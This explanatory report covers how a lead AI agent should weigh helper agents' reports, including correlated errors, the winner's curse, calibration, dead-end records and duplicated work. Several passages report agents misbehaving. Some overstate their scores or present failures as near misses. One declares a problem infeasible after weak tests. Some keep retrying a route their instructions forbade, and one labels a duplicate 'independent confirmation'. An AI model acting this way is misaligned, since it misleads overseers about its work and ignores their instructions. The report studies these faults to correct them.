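On any single question, the copies did behave like independent draws, but the draws were centred on the same wrong number. How much a lead can infer from the three failures therefore depends on what "finds the solution half the time" means. It could mean that every attempt has an even chance of finding a solution if there is one, in which case three failures lower the chance that one exists to 5%. It could also mean that the model always finds half of the solutions that exist and never finds the rest. Then three failures leave the chance at 18%, and more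 failures don't lower it further. Fortuna and Bertalanič's results look more like this second case. Many failures by copies are good evidence that this model won't succeed with this approach, but much weaker evidence that the approach can't work.

Three rounds of debate between agents removed 93% of the disagreement within teams but left their shared error almost unchanged. More random sampling changed the teams' error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced it by 6.6% compared with teams of a single model, although no mixture beat the best model on its own.

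These were fairly small models making estimates without tools. A research agent can run an experiment and learn something its copies don't know, so the figure of 1.1 probably doesn't apply to a fleet. But larger models share errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, it is usually 0.1 to 0.3. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer, which are the ones a fleet is most likely to use.

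Something similar happens when agents write programs. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search for a good machine-learning program by trying many variants. The agents often rewrote nearly the same program. In one of the systems, 46% of the variants hit a bug that had already occurred in the same run.

The twenty false claims can also share the same mistake, in which case a check will probably catch all of them or none. An average of 0.2 false claims still pass, but they pass in occasional batches of twenty that seem to confirm one another. A lead that treats agreement as confirmation will be most confident in those cases.

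### Picking the best-looking result

A lead usually passes on the best result it has received, and the best of many results tends to look better than it is. Suppose a thousand helpers each write a program, every program is right 60% of the time, and each helper tests its own on 100 cases. The best program will get about 75 of them right by luck alone. The helper that reports 75% is telling the truth about its test, but its program will get only about 60% of new cases right.

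How much to discount the winner depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true quality varies with standard deviation *s* and the test adds random error with standard deviation *e*, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate is roughly

*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

times its measured advantage. In the example, *s* is zero and the whole advantage is luck. If *s* and *e* are equal, half of it is real.

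Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best. When a system used the same 16 test questions throughout to choose between versions, its final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on separate questions. With 256 test questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. They found the same effect in GEPA, an existing tool for improving prompts. Starting from its own best program and using 16 questions, GEPA measured a gain of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

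The remedy is to test the winner again on cases that played no part in choosing it. In Hu and Tang's experiments, retesting on 64 fresh questions removed the average bias, though individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. The winner may still be the right choice. Stricter rules for accepting a new version didn't improve the final results in those experiments, so the lead's main mistake would be to report the winning score as an unbiased measurement.

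Written reports probably have a similar problem, although nobody seems to have measured it. If a lead agent forwards the most convincing of a thousand reports, it selects for persuasive writing as well as good work.

### Runs that leave no result

Selection can also happen before the lead chooses anything, because some runs never produce a result to compare. In Au and colleagues' study, a system called AIDE made ten attempts at each of nine prediction tasks, and only 73 of the 90 runs produced a valid submission. Au and colleagues point out that researchers commonly average only the successful runs, which hides the failures.

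The paper's own table shows how misleading it can be to average only the runs that produced a submission. On one task, AIDE averaged 0.969, and a modified version that shared information about bugs among all the program variants within a run averaged 0.967. But AIDE produced a submission in only six of its ten runs, while the modified version did so in all ten. If a missing submission counts as zero, AIDE's average drops to 0.58. Zero may be too harsh, but a reader who sees only the first two averages will choose AIDE without knowing how often it failed.

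To calculate a fleet's success rate, the lead should divide the number of successes by the number of agents it assigned, not by the number that reported back. If it assigned 100 agents and received 30 reports, 27 of them successful, the true rate could be anywhere from 27% to 97%. Calling it 90% assumes that the agents that didn't report did as well as the others, when many of them may have crashed or run out of time.

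### Calibration and the Brier score

A lead could learn more from each report if the helper said how likely the report was to be right. This works best if the helper is calibrated, meaning its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

An agent that solves a tenth of its tasks and says "10%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the lead choose among its results. Confidence also has to be higher on the tasks the agent solves than on the ones it fails. Researchers measure this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

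The Brier score reflects both qualities. If an agent states probability *p*, its penalty is (*p* − 1)² when the claim is true and *p*² when it is false. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. Consider an agent with a 30% chance of being right:

- If it says 30%, it expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.
- If it says 90%, it expects a penalty of 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57.

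In general, an agent that reports *p* when its true chance is *q* expects a penalty of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². It can't change *q*(1 − *q*), and (*p* − *q*)² is zero only when *p* = *q*, so its best answer is the true probability. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, uses this property to train agents. If the penalty were the distance between *p* and the outcome, not the square of that distance, an agent whose true chance is below 50% would do best by reporting 0%.

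Two reference points help in reading Brier scores. An agent that always says 50% gets 0.25, so an agent with a higher score would have done better by saying 50% every time. An agent that always states its true average success rate *q* gets *q*(1 − *q*), which is 0.09 when it succeeds 10% of the time.

### How well agents predict their own success

The test closest to the work of a research fleet measured a model's confidence before the work started. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Agents running the same model family then worked on them for almost three weeks. The researchers excluded problems that turned out to be already solved or badly stated, which left 87.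 The model had given these an average chance of 61.7%, and the agents solved nine, or 10.3%.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The Brier score was 0.351, worse than always saying 50%. But the AUROC was 0.714, so the estimates still helped rank the problems. Some of the overconfidence may come from selection. The model chose problems on which its estimate was high, and these would include many it had overestimated. A lead that lets helpers volunteer for tasks would face the same effect.

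In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 difficult programming tasks and had a separate copy of it estimate the chance of success. The copy made estimates before the work began, during it from the partial transcript, and afterwards from the finished code. In a further test, the copy had to look for bugs before giving its final estimate.

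| Model | Actual success | Before | Halfway | Three-quarters | After | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Confidence fell during the work by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop does not seem to reflect growing realism. Confidence recovered once the models saw the finished code. For all three models, estimates made before any work had a slightly higher AUROC than the ordinary estimates made afterwards, although the differences were too small to be sure of. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is.

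Other studies disagree about how confidence changes during a task. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked ten models for a confidence estimate after every tool call in a programming task. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents and found that their forecasts started near complete success and fell towards the actual result. Part of the disagreement may come from who makes the estimate, because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy that had only read the transcript.

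How well an agent's confidence partway through a run predicts success also depends on the type of task. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested five open models on questions that mostly required long web searches. Halfway through, the agents' average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. No signal the researchers tried at that point had an average AUROC above 0.60, while stated confidence at the last step had an AUROC of 0.85. Agents kept abandoning one line of search for another, so their confidence halfway through often concerned an approach they later dropped. On programming tasks, where agents changed direction less often, halfway confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78.

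After the work, overconfidence is common but no longer universal. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) had agents rebuild programs without seeing the original code, then estimate their own scores on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 guessed about 20 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave itself a score in the mid-90s for work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually guessed more than 10 points too low, so a lead that halved every helper's estimate would usually push Opus 5's even further below its real score. But Opus 5 sometimes guessed far too high. When it and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to rebuild the PHP language, both guessed about 70, and the real scores were 7 and 14.5.

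Models judge their answers to ordinary questions much better than this. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as a human tester's 0.105. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, scored 0.149, better than the 0.19 it would have got by stating its average accuracy every time. On Kaddour and colleagues' programming tasks, Opus 4.5 scored 0.34 before the work and 0.36 after it, both worse than the 0.20 it would have got by stating its average success rate. So a model that judges its answers fairly well may still be poor at judging the success of a long piece of work.

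In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents working on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores, and extra reasoning had almost no effect on the error. More information about the task reduced it, especially when that information included details of the protocol. A lead can act on this by telling helpers exactly how it will judge their work.

### Turning stated confidence into a usable number

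Overconfident estimates lead to bad decisions even if the agent reasons sensibly from them. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high, so many models accepted too many contracts. Some, especially the Sonnet models, became more selective after seeing their failures. A lead agent that lets helpers decide whether to continue should probably show them their past results.

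The lead can also correct the estimates itself by recording what each model said and what happened. In Khaitan and colleagues' table, claims made with "80-something per cent" confidence were right 37.5% of the time, and those made with "50-something" were right about 5% of the time. But those frequencies apply only to problems of similar difficulty, so for a harder set the lead has to combine the model's confidence with a new base rate.

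GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had given a chance of at least 70% to 6 of the 9 problems it solved and to 20 of the 78 it didn't, so high confidence was about 2.6 times as common among the problems it solved. If the lead expects the same model to solve 2% of a harder set, the odds calculation raises the chance to about 5% for a problem with high confidence and lowers it to about 0.9% for one with lower confidence. A stated 80% then means a chance of only about 5%, but the lead can still use it to decide where to send helpers first. The factor of 2.6 is very rough because it is based on only nine solved problems, and a lead should update it as results come in.

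It should apply the factor once, no matter how many copies report the same confidence. Even different models can agree on a wrong answer. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure before the work on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When the models acted as reviewers and had to look for bugs, they agreed on only 44% of tasks but were right on 38% of those.

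Looking for bugs costs more than twice as much as an ordinary review, and it isn't always worth it. It lowered GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence equally in good and bad code, so the lead could have got better calibration by adjusting the ordinary estimates with past results. It lowered the other two models' confidence more in bad code than in good, which no such adjustment can do, but the sample was too small to establish the difference firmly.

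In long searches, Li and colleagues got better results by letting agents finish and starting again if the final confidence was low than by interrupting them whenever their confidence dropped. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 90%, 88% had failed, and these runs included 76% of all failures. When an agent started again, it also had the information that the previous answer was probably wrong, which may have kept it from repeating that answer.

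None of this replaces a check. Passing the check multiplied the odds by 95 in the example of a thousand agents, while high confidence multiplied them by only 2.6 in the conjecture study. A lead with 22 claims to examine can check them all and ignore confidence, but with 357 it can use confidence to decide which to check first.

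## Recording a dead end so that others can use it

A lead agent can check a claimed success, but it rarely has a quick way to check a claimed dead end. Repeating the attempt would take about as much work as the original, and failures are recorded to avoid that work. Other agents therefore have to judge a dead end from its record, a short structured entry in the shared store with what an agent tried, how it failed, how broadly the failure applies and what to try next.

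Remembering a failure often isn't enough to avoid repeating it. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents puzzles in which a legal move can make a level unsolvable without warning. Agents that learned their level was unsolvable started again, but most played into another dead end, whether or not they had a memory of the failed attempt. They chose moves that made visible progress and paid too little attention to the options each move left open. A list of past moves doesn't correct that habit unless it also shows which move made the level unsolvable and why.

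### What goes into a record

Wang, who argued that agents need no publication credit for recording failures, also designed a format for the records. Each one covers a single finished attempt. Four parts are free text: the route the agent tried, what it observed, why the route failed and a recommended alternative. The other five are labels from fixed lists:

| Label | Meaning | Allowed values |
|---|---|---|
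| Layer | Where the fault lay | Implementation, communication or method; in the equation experiments also hypothesis or measurement |
| Scope | How far the failure reaches | Local, limited to a regime (a range of conditions) or general |
| Degree | What kind of failure it was | Contradicted, partial, inconclusive, unstable, artifact-driven or overclaimed |
| Action | What to do about the route | Retry, change method, narrow the claim or abandon the route |
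| Risk | How it could mislead later work | Low (omission), medium (drift) or high (false progress) |

The fixed lists make the writer choose a specific explanation. "It didn't work" could mean that the code had a bug or that the idea was wrong, and the next agent should respond very differently to each. The alternative matters too, because without it the store only lists what not to do.

Wang keeps the records short so that an agent can read all of them before it starts. In one experiment they averaged about 300 tokens, so 58 records would total roughly 17,000 tokens. Ten thousand records would total three million, so a large fleet needs an index. *AgentX* (2026) describes such an index for experiments on a commercial recommender system, where agents look up failures by the stage of the system, the business objective, the group of users or content affected, and the kind of change.

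In Wang's design, a separate agent called the curator writes the record of a failed attempt from the files left behind, such as the code, its output and any notes. An agent describing its own failure may present it as a near miss, whereas the curator can see what ran. This advantage is plausible given how often agents overstate their work, but Wang didn't compare curators' records with ones written by the failed agents.

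Before its next experiment, the research agent must mark each record as adopted or rejected and give a reason that refers to the specific failure. This makes the records harder to skip but still lets the agent reject any that don't fit its situation. Later readers can see from the reasons which records influenced the experiment.

### What the records achieved

Wang tested the records on 38 scientific programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A program checked every answer.

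| What the agent had to go on | Tasks solved | Pass rate | Size of the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first attempt) | 12 | 31.6% | None |
| Nothing (plain retry) | 12 | 31.6% | None |
| One record of one failure | 14 | 36.8% | 296 tokens |
| Raw code and output from earlier attempts | 17 | 44.7% | 1,109 tokens |
| One record distilled from three failures | 18 | 47.4% | 795 tokens |

These differences are small. One record led to two more solved tasks than a plain retry, which could easily be luck. The distilled record led to one more than raw debugging, but it was used for a fourth attempt, while raw debugging allowed only three. A fourth round of raw debugging might have solved another task too. The clearer benefit is that the records were shorter than the raw material and the results were not noticeably worse.

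Shorter records take tokens to write. The curator used about 19,000 tokens for a record of one failure and 27,000 for a distilled one. In total, a typical task took about 53,000 tokens with a record of one failure, 56,000 with raw debugging and 101,000 with a distilled record. An attempt took very roughly 17,000 tokens, so a record of one failure saves more tokens than it takes to write if it prevents two repeats. This seems easy in a fleet of hundreds, provided that other agents would have tried the same route.

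The results on new problems look more impressive. Wang had agents simulate a pair of equations that describe how a current and a wave affect each other. Earlier tests on these and related equations had produced 15 records of successes and 43 of failures. Agents then tackled three new questions, with up to three rounds for each. They solved none without the records, one with only the records of successes, and all three with only the records of failures or with both kinds.

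This is a pilot study, with three questions and one result for each combination. The distinction between positive and negative records is also less clear than it sounds, because a negative record can include a setting that worked. In one question, a steep front of water runs into a solitary wave, and the agent solved it by adding viscosity to smooth the front. It took the viscosity value, 0.05, from a negative record, where the curator had noted that it worked for the same kind of front. The record also contained a warning that a setting safe for smooth waves was far too weak for steep ones. This combination of a failure, its limits and a working alternative is probably what helped.

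Records can also mislead agents working on a different problem. Wang gave agents four tasks on a new pair of equations. They solved none without records, two with records from the first pair, and three with records from the new pair. On one task, the old records led the agent to a method that suited the first equations but was unstable for the new ones. With both sets of records, the agents again solved three tasks, but missed one that they had solved with the old records alone.

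### Three timeouts and a regression

In task 072, one of the 38, agents had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. The data had 16,540 examples, each with 17 channels and 200 time points, and the agents had only an ordinary processor.

The first attempt trained a U-Net, a type of neural network, for 30 passes through the data and ran out of time. The second agent saw the code and the error, and cut the number of training steps thirtyfold, from about 7,800 to 260. But it also made each batch eight times as large, so the number of passes fell only from 30 to eight, and this attempt ran out of time too. So did a third attempt with a smaller U-Net.

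Each agent had blamed the timeout on its settings. The curator read all three attempts and treated them as one failed approach, because every version trained a large network on a slow processor. It recommended fitting a separate linear regression for each channel instead, which a standard least-squares routine can solve without a training loop. The next agent received only this record, followed the advice and passed.

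In Wang's terms, this failure is limited to a regime, because the U-Net might have worked on a graphics processor. Even after three failures, it would have been false to record that "neural networks don't work for this task". The accurate statement that all three versions ran out of time on this processor was enough to justify the change of method.

### The registry in AutoScientists

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) describes a longer-running use of such records. The system usually has nine agents, three of which are analysts that propose experiments, while the other six run them. The agents organise themselves into teams, and each team keeps a dead-end registry that the other teams can read. Each entry gives the setting an agent changed, the new value, the effect on the score and the analyst's explanation.

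One of their tests was to improve a program that trains a small language model for five minutes. The score is the number of bits the trained model needs per byte of unseen text, so lower is better. In a run of 75 experiments, the system rejected 67, so most of what the agents learned was what didn't work.

The same program gets a slightly different score each time it runs, so the system needs a rule for noise. To measure the noise, it runs some programs twice with different random seeds. From *n* such pairs of scores, *a* and *b*, it calculates

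σ = √( Σ(*a* − *b*)² / 2*n* ),

where the 2 is there because the difference between two runs has twice the variance of one. If a new program beats the current best by more than 2σ, it becomes the new best. If it wins by less, an agent runs it again with another seed, and it has to win both times. A program that wins only once goes down as a near miss.

This rule guards against false successes much better than against false dead ends. A program that does no better on its first run is not run again, even if the difference is well within the noise. In this run σ was about 0.001, and three of the seven accepted improvements were worth only about 0.0005. If each program is scored once, with normally distributed noise, an improvement of that size has about a 36% chance of looking like no improvement. Three of the ten dead ends that Gao and colleagues list as examples include a value that scored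 worse by 0.0006 or less. "Inconclusive" would be a fairer label for those values, and a second run would be an easy way to check them.

The system gives up on routes in stages. Analysts may not propose a value within a range that has already failed unless they state what is different this time. They also give low priority to a direction, such as increasing a particular setting, if at least three experiments have changed the score by less than σ on average. Directions with fewer than three experiments get a bonus so that agents don't neglect them after one bad result. When a team has found nothing for a while, for example in its last ten experiments, the agents reopen discussion and can retire the team's direction, merge the team with another or split it.

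A registry doesn't supply new ideas. Gao and colleagues gave AutoScientists and a single agent the same list of dead ends and the same already improved program. AutoScientists accepted seven improvements in 93 experiments, though one was only a remeasurement of the starting score, while the single agent found none in 100. The single agent kept adjusting settings that were already close to their best values, and never proposed the change that gave AutoScientists its first improvement.

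Closed directions were sometimes worth reopening. In a run without analysts, three of the seven improvements came from agents trying directions that another team had closed or skipped. Two of these raised the MLP ratio, which sets the size of part of each layer, first to 5 and then to 6. A ratio of 5 had been a dead end in the 75-experiment run. Other settings had changed by the time it succeeded, and the best value of one setting often depends on the others.

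### How one bad record can close a route for everyone

The main objection to shared dead-end records is that a wrong one misleads the whole fleet. Suppose 100 agents work separately, and each has a 5% chance of trying a particular route. The chance that at least one tries it is 99.4%. If a record falsely marks the route as a dead end and lowers each agent's chance to 0.1%, the chance that any agent tries it falls to 9.5%. A fleet that shares nothing wastes a lot of work, but one agent's mistake is less likely to stop the others from trying the route.

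Agents easily produce such records because they tend to draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. In *CaliMem*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built an agent that selects training data for biological models. In one run, the agent was already using a filter when it tried giving cell types more equal weight, and the score fell from 0.860 to 0.853. It recorded the score correctly but concluded that rebalancing doesn't help, which was much too broad a conclusion from a test with one filter. It read this conclusion before every later decision and never tried rebalancing with another filter.

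*CaliMem* therefore keeps evidence separate from claims and makes the agent predict each result before it runs an experiment. The agent must also record its reasons and what outcome would count against them. In an example adapted from another run, the agent predicts a gain of 0.01 but sees a loss of 0.007. This surprise leads it to suspect that rebalancing conflicts with the filter, so it records that the combination failed but doesn't rule out rebalancing itself.

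An agent can rule out too much after one failure. In a game in *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), an agent using Claude Opus 5 fused jade with opal and got slag. A later version of its instructions prohibited all fusions at the two higher levels, although the agent had tried only that combination. The agent's score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes. The prohibition may not have caused this, but it prevented the agent from testing whether other fusions would raise its score.

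Shared memory can help or harm agents in the same system. *AgentFugue* (2026) describes two web searches by teams of three agents. In one, an agent used a teammate's notes on failed leads as a starting point. It checked the most promising lead, confirmed that it was a dead end, and used what the teammate had learned to write a better query. In the other, the shared notes made an agent so confident in a candidate answer that it ignored firm requirements in the question.

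### Giving up with 110 hours left

The harm from closing routes too early is clearest in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' two submissions and rejected both.

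One agent had to find a way to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain kind of model has seen. It considered six approaches and discarded them all within fourteen hours, mostly after small tests on artificial data. With 110 hours left, it argued that no such detector could exist instead of looking for a seventh approach. One of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". An automated reviewer that the agent consulted had raised the same objection, but the agent mostly responded to such criticism by adding caveats.

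The other agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods. It got some positive results from the first, dropped the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. A list of failures would omit the two dropped methods because the agent never tested them, so a lead also needs to know which approaches nobody has tried.

Both agents began with their most ambitious idea. Because they rejected ideas after weak tests, they discarded the best ones first and ended up with the least interesting. In a fleet, they might also have recorded those early ideas as dead ends, and other agents would then have avoided them.

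Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The task also required the agents to submit a paper, which may have encouraged them to turn failed attempts into a negative finding. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol, that agent also relied on experiments that were too small.

### "Failed" and "infeasible"

Calling an approach "infeasible" rules out attempts that nobody has made, so the claim needs a reason that applies to those too, such as a proof, a counterexample or an exhaustive search. Failed attempts alone support only the narrower statement that the approach "failed under these conditions". The detector agent had evidence for the narrower statement but published the broader one, and a person overruled one of Reboot's helpers for a similar mistake.

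The puzzles in *LongPuzzleBench* show what a justified claim of infeasibility looks like. Zhang and colleagues certified that some positions were lost, and in one example they used exhaustive search to confirm that no sequence of moves could solve the level from there. That result applies only to the position, because the level was still solvable and the agent could restart it. A report that something is infeasible should therefore also state exactly what the claim covers.

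Some dead ends fall between the two. A route that would need a thousand times the available computing power has not been proved impossible, but a lead can reasonably set it aside. The record should then include an estimate of the computing power needed, so that a reader with more computing power or a more efficient method can reconsider the route.

### Rules for scope, expiry and reopening

Nobody seems to have tested a complete set of rules for dead-end records, but these cases suggest some.

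A record's scope should at first be as narrow as the evidence. If an agent tried one combination of settings, the record should cover only that combination, and any broader suspicion should go in a separate field marked as a guess. The scope should widen only after someone varies the conditions and the route fails again. Repeating the same attempt isn't enough, because copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. In *SearchOS-V1* (2026), a shared memory counts how often each failure recurs, and the advice not to retry gets stronger as the count rises. That makes sense for a website that blocks every visitor, but in research it could turn one shared error into a firm rule.

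A fleet can also require more evidence before a failure enters the shared store. *MemCo* (2026) describes agents that keep individual failures private and share a general pattern only after it passes a Wilson threshold, a statistical test that is harder to pass with few observations. If a route fails *n* times out of *n*, the 95% lower limit on its failure rate is about *n*/(*n* + 3.84), or 21% after one failure and 72% after ten, assuming independent attempts. The threshold works well for actions that agents repeat often. But a resource-intensive research route may fail only once, and under this rule other agents would not hear about it. It is better to share that failure immediately, with a narrow scope.

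Advice based on a dead end should be only as strong as the evidence. *AgentX* treats a failed combination as a high-risk region for future proposals, which agents can avoid or investigate more carefully. This is a sensible default unless the approach has been proved not to work.

Records should also expire. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date, and they recommend reporting the model and date with each failure and repeating the tests as new models arrive. Wang's format has no field for the model, the date or the conditions under which to try again. Good reasons for a record to expire include a new model, a new tool, a larger budget or a change in the program that the experiment started from. A proved lemma can be another, as with the zero-counting argument that needed one missing theorem. An expired record should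 stay in the store, since its evidence is still true, but it should no longer discourage anyone from retesting the route.

Agents need to be able to reopen a dead end, but they shouldn't do so automatically. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) reports that agents tested 100 rounds of training at least six times across several runs. This approach failed because of overfitting, meaning the model learned its training examples too closely. The instructions explicitly told the agents not to test it again, but they kept deciding that "this time the context is different".

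AutoScientists' rule requires an agent to state what has changed before it retries a failed route, but this wouldn't necessarily prevent pointless retries, because something has always changed. The change should affect the recorded cause of the failure. If 100 rounds caused overfitting, a much larger dataset is a good reason to try again, but a new random seed isn't. The agent should also predict the result and start with the smallest test that could prove the prediction wrong. If the route fails again, the agent can add a second set of conditions under which it failed to the record.

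To check whether a lesson follows from what happened in a failed run, an agent needs the original evidence as well as the conclusion. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) compares agents that receive only the lessons from earlier runs with agents that can also look up the runs themselves, and recommends keeping failed runs together with their evidence. A lead could also have a few agents retest randomly chosen dead ends to estimate how often the fleet's records of them are wrong.

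### One failure, reported twice

Early in the 75-experiment run of AutoScientists, an agent reduced the language model from eight layers to six. The score got much worse. A bad report of this failure would be:

> Tried fewer layers. Much worse. Don't reduce depth.

Every part of this except the last sentence is true. A better report, using the figures that Gao and colleagues give, might be:

> I reduced the layers from 8 to 6, keeping the aspect ratio at 64, in one five-minute run on one H100, using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The score worsened from 0.9948 to 1.0226, far more than noise. The model also shrank from 50 to 26 million parameters. I think the lost capacity outweighed the gain in speed, but I haven't tested that separately. I also haven't tested 7 layers, or fewer layers in a wider model. I wouldn't repeat this setting, but if the model gets wider, I would try reducing the layers again,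 starting with 7.

The second report is longer, but it gives a later agent enough information to decide whether the failure still applies. The parameter count is especially useful because it shows that removing a quarter of the layers removed almost half of the parameters, presumably since the program also makes the model narrower when it has fewer layers.

Later in the run, the agents increased the aspect ratio to 96, which made the model wider and brought it to 94 million parameters. Another agent then reduced the layers from eight to seven. This time the model lost only 8% of its parameters and completed 14% more training steps in the same five minutes. The score improved by 0.0019, the last of the run's seven improvements.

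## Reporting work that overlaps

A dead-end record can stop an agent from repeating work that another agent has finished, but two agents may still do the same work at the same time. Each then usually reports the result as its own, and the lead has to work out how much the two reports show together.

How to report overlapping work depends on the kind of overlap. *Wasted duplication* occurs when agents repeat each other's work by accident and the repeat adds nothing. *Deliberate replication* means repeating work to check whether the result holds, as the agents in AutoScientists do when they rerun a promising program with another random seed. In a *partial overlap*, only some of the work is the same, for example when two agents each prove five lemmas and two of the lemmas are the same.

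Two similar programs with the same score could be a careful replication, a copy or an accident, and the finished work often won't show which. The agent therefore has to report what it had seen of the others' work, when it started and from which version, and what it did differently. An agent can confirm an earlier result by reaching it with another method, without having seen it, but not by copying it.

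### Two features built twice

*Stateless Language Agents* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) traces a clear case of duplication in CORAL, a system whose parallel agents choose their own experiments and share a log of attempts and notes. Four agents were rewriting libexpat, a library that reads XML files, in assembly language, and an evaluator scored every version.

Almost three hours into the run, agent A raised the best score to 8.42. Agent B took A's program as its starting point, and both agents chose the same next step, a check for attributes whose names become identical once their prefixes are expanded. A submitted its version first. Two minutes later, B submitted a nearly identical one that used the same name for the main helper function. B had read the log at the start of its session, before A's submission, and hadn't looked again.

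Both agents noticed the duplication. A recorded it in the shared notes, and B filed its own result as an independent confirmation. Both then picked the same next feature, a set of checks on prefixes that XML reserves. This time B posted a note claiming the feature so that its teammates would avoid it. But A had not listed these notes since B posted, so it built the feature too, and again submitted first.

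| Minutes | Agent | Feature | Score | Gain over its starting version | Gain over the best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Duplicate attributes | 8.74 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | B | Duplicate attributes | 8.74 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 10 | A | Reserved prefixes | 9.79 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 13 | B | Reserved prefixes | 9.79 | 1.05 | 0 |

CORAL marked both of B's attempts as improvements, because it compared each one with the version that B had started from.

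The phrase "independent confirmation" is true in the narrow sense that B hadn't copied A. But the agents ran on the same model, started from the same code and wrote almost the same thing, so if A had misunderstood the XML rules, B probably would have too. The repeat mainly confirmed that the evaluator gives similar programs the same score. A more useful report would have been:

> I built the same check as attempt 101, with almost the same code. I started from attempt 97 and last read the log before 101 appeared. The score is the same, so this adds nothing to the best version.

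### What a log of finished work leaves out

A log like CORAL's records an attempt only when the attempt ends. If attempts take an hour, the log contains nothing started in the past hour. A fleet of a thousand busy agents therefore has about a thousand attempts under way at any moment that are not in the log.

This matters more because agents tend to have similar ideas. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on building a game, 18 of them created a branch named "mvp-game-loop".

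Gao and colleagues tested AutoScientists with no sharing. Six agents worked on the five-minute training program, each with a private copy and no view of the others' results. Five of the six found the same first improvement, halving the batch size, within their first two experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that duplicates took up about a third of the 50 experiments, or about 17. Those five agents ran only ten experiments between them in their first two rounds, so the estimate must include other repeats.

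The agents later found different improvements that couldn't be combined. Their best program scored 0.9833, compared with 0.9777 for the full system (lower is better). The isolated agents also had no analysts or team discussions, so the missing records don't explain the whole gap. How much isolation hurt performance also varied by task. On a task involving communication between cells, the score fell from 0.924 to 0.435. On another, predicting a side effect of drugs on the heart, the isolated agents scored 0.853, the same as the average of three runs of the full system.

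In a further test, the agents kept the shared results, dead ends and task queues but couldn't comment on one another's proposals. Different teams then tried the same ranges of settings. After 50 experiments, they had not matched what an earlier run of the full system achieved in 27. This is a single run, but it suggests that a shared record of past work doesn't replace discussion of what to do next.

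### Ways to keep agents apart

The simplest remedy is for agents to announce what they are about to try. In *CAIRN* (Xu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), agents do this through a shared graph that holds planned investigations, called "intents", alongside the facts that support them. An announcement helps only if the other agents see it before they commit themselves, which is why B's note failed.

Mao, Gu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* with a system called DELM. Its agents are instructed to read the shared record before each new subproblem, and each reading shows only what has changed. In one run, an agent tuning an optical device learned that another had just claimed the same five parameters, so it stopped its search and returned to a different part of the design.

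Mao and colleagues also tried hiding who was working on what. With the full system, two GPT-6-Astra agents finished 1.54 times as fast as one, and two Claude Opus 5.5 agents finished 2.02 times as fast as one. Without this information, two agents were slower than one, at 0.87 and 0.82 times its speed. The results come from only ten tasks, but the effect is large for both models.

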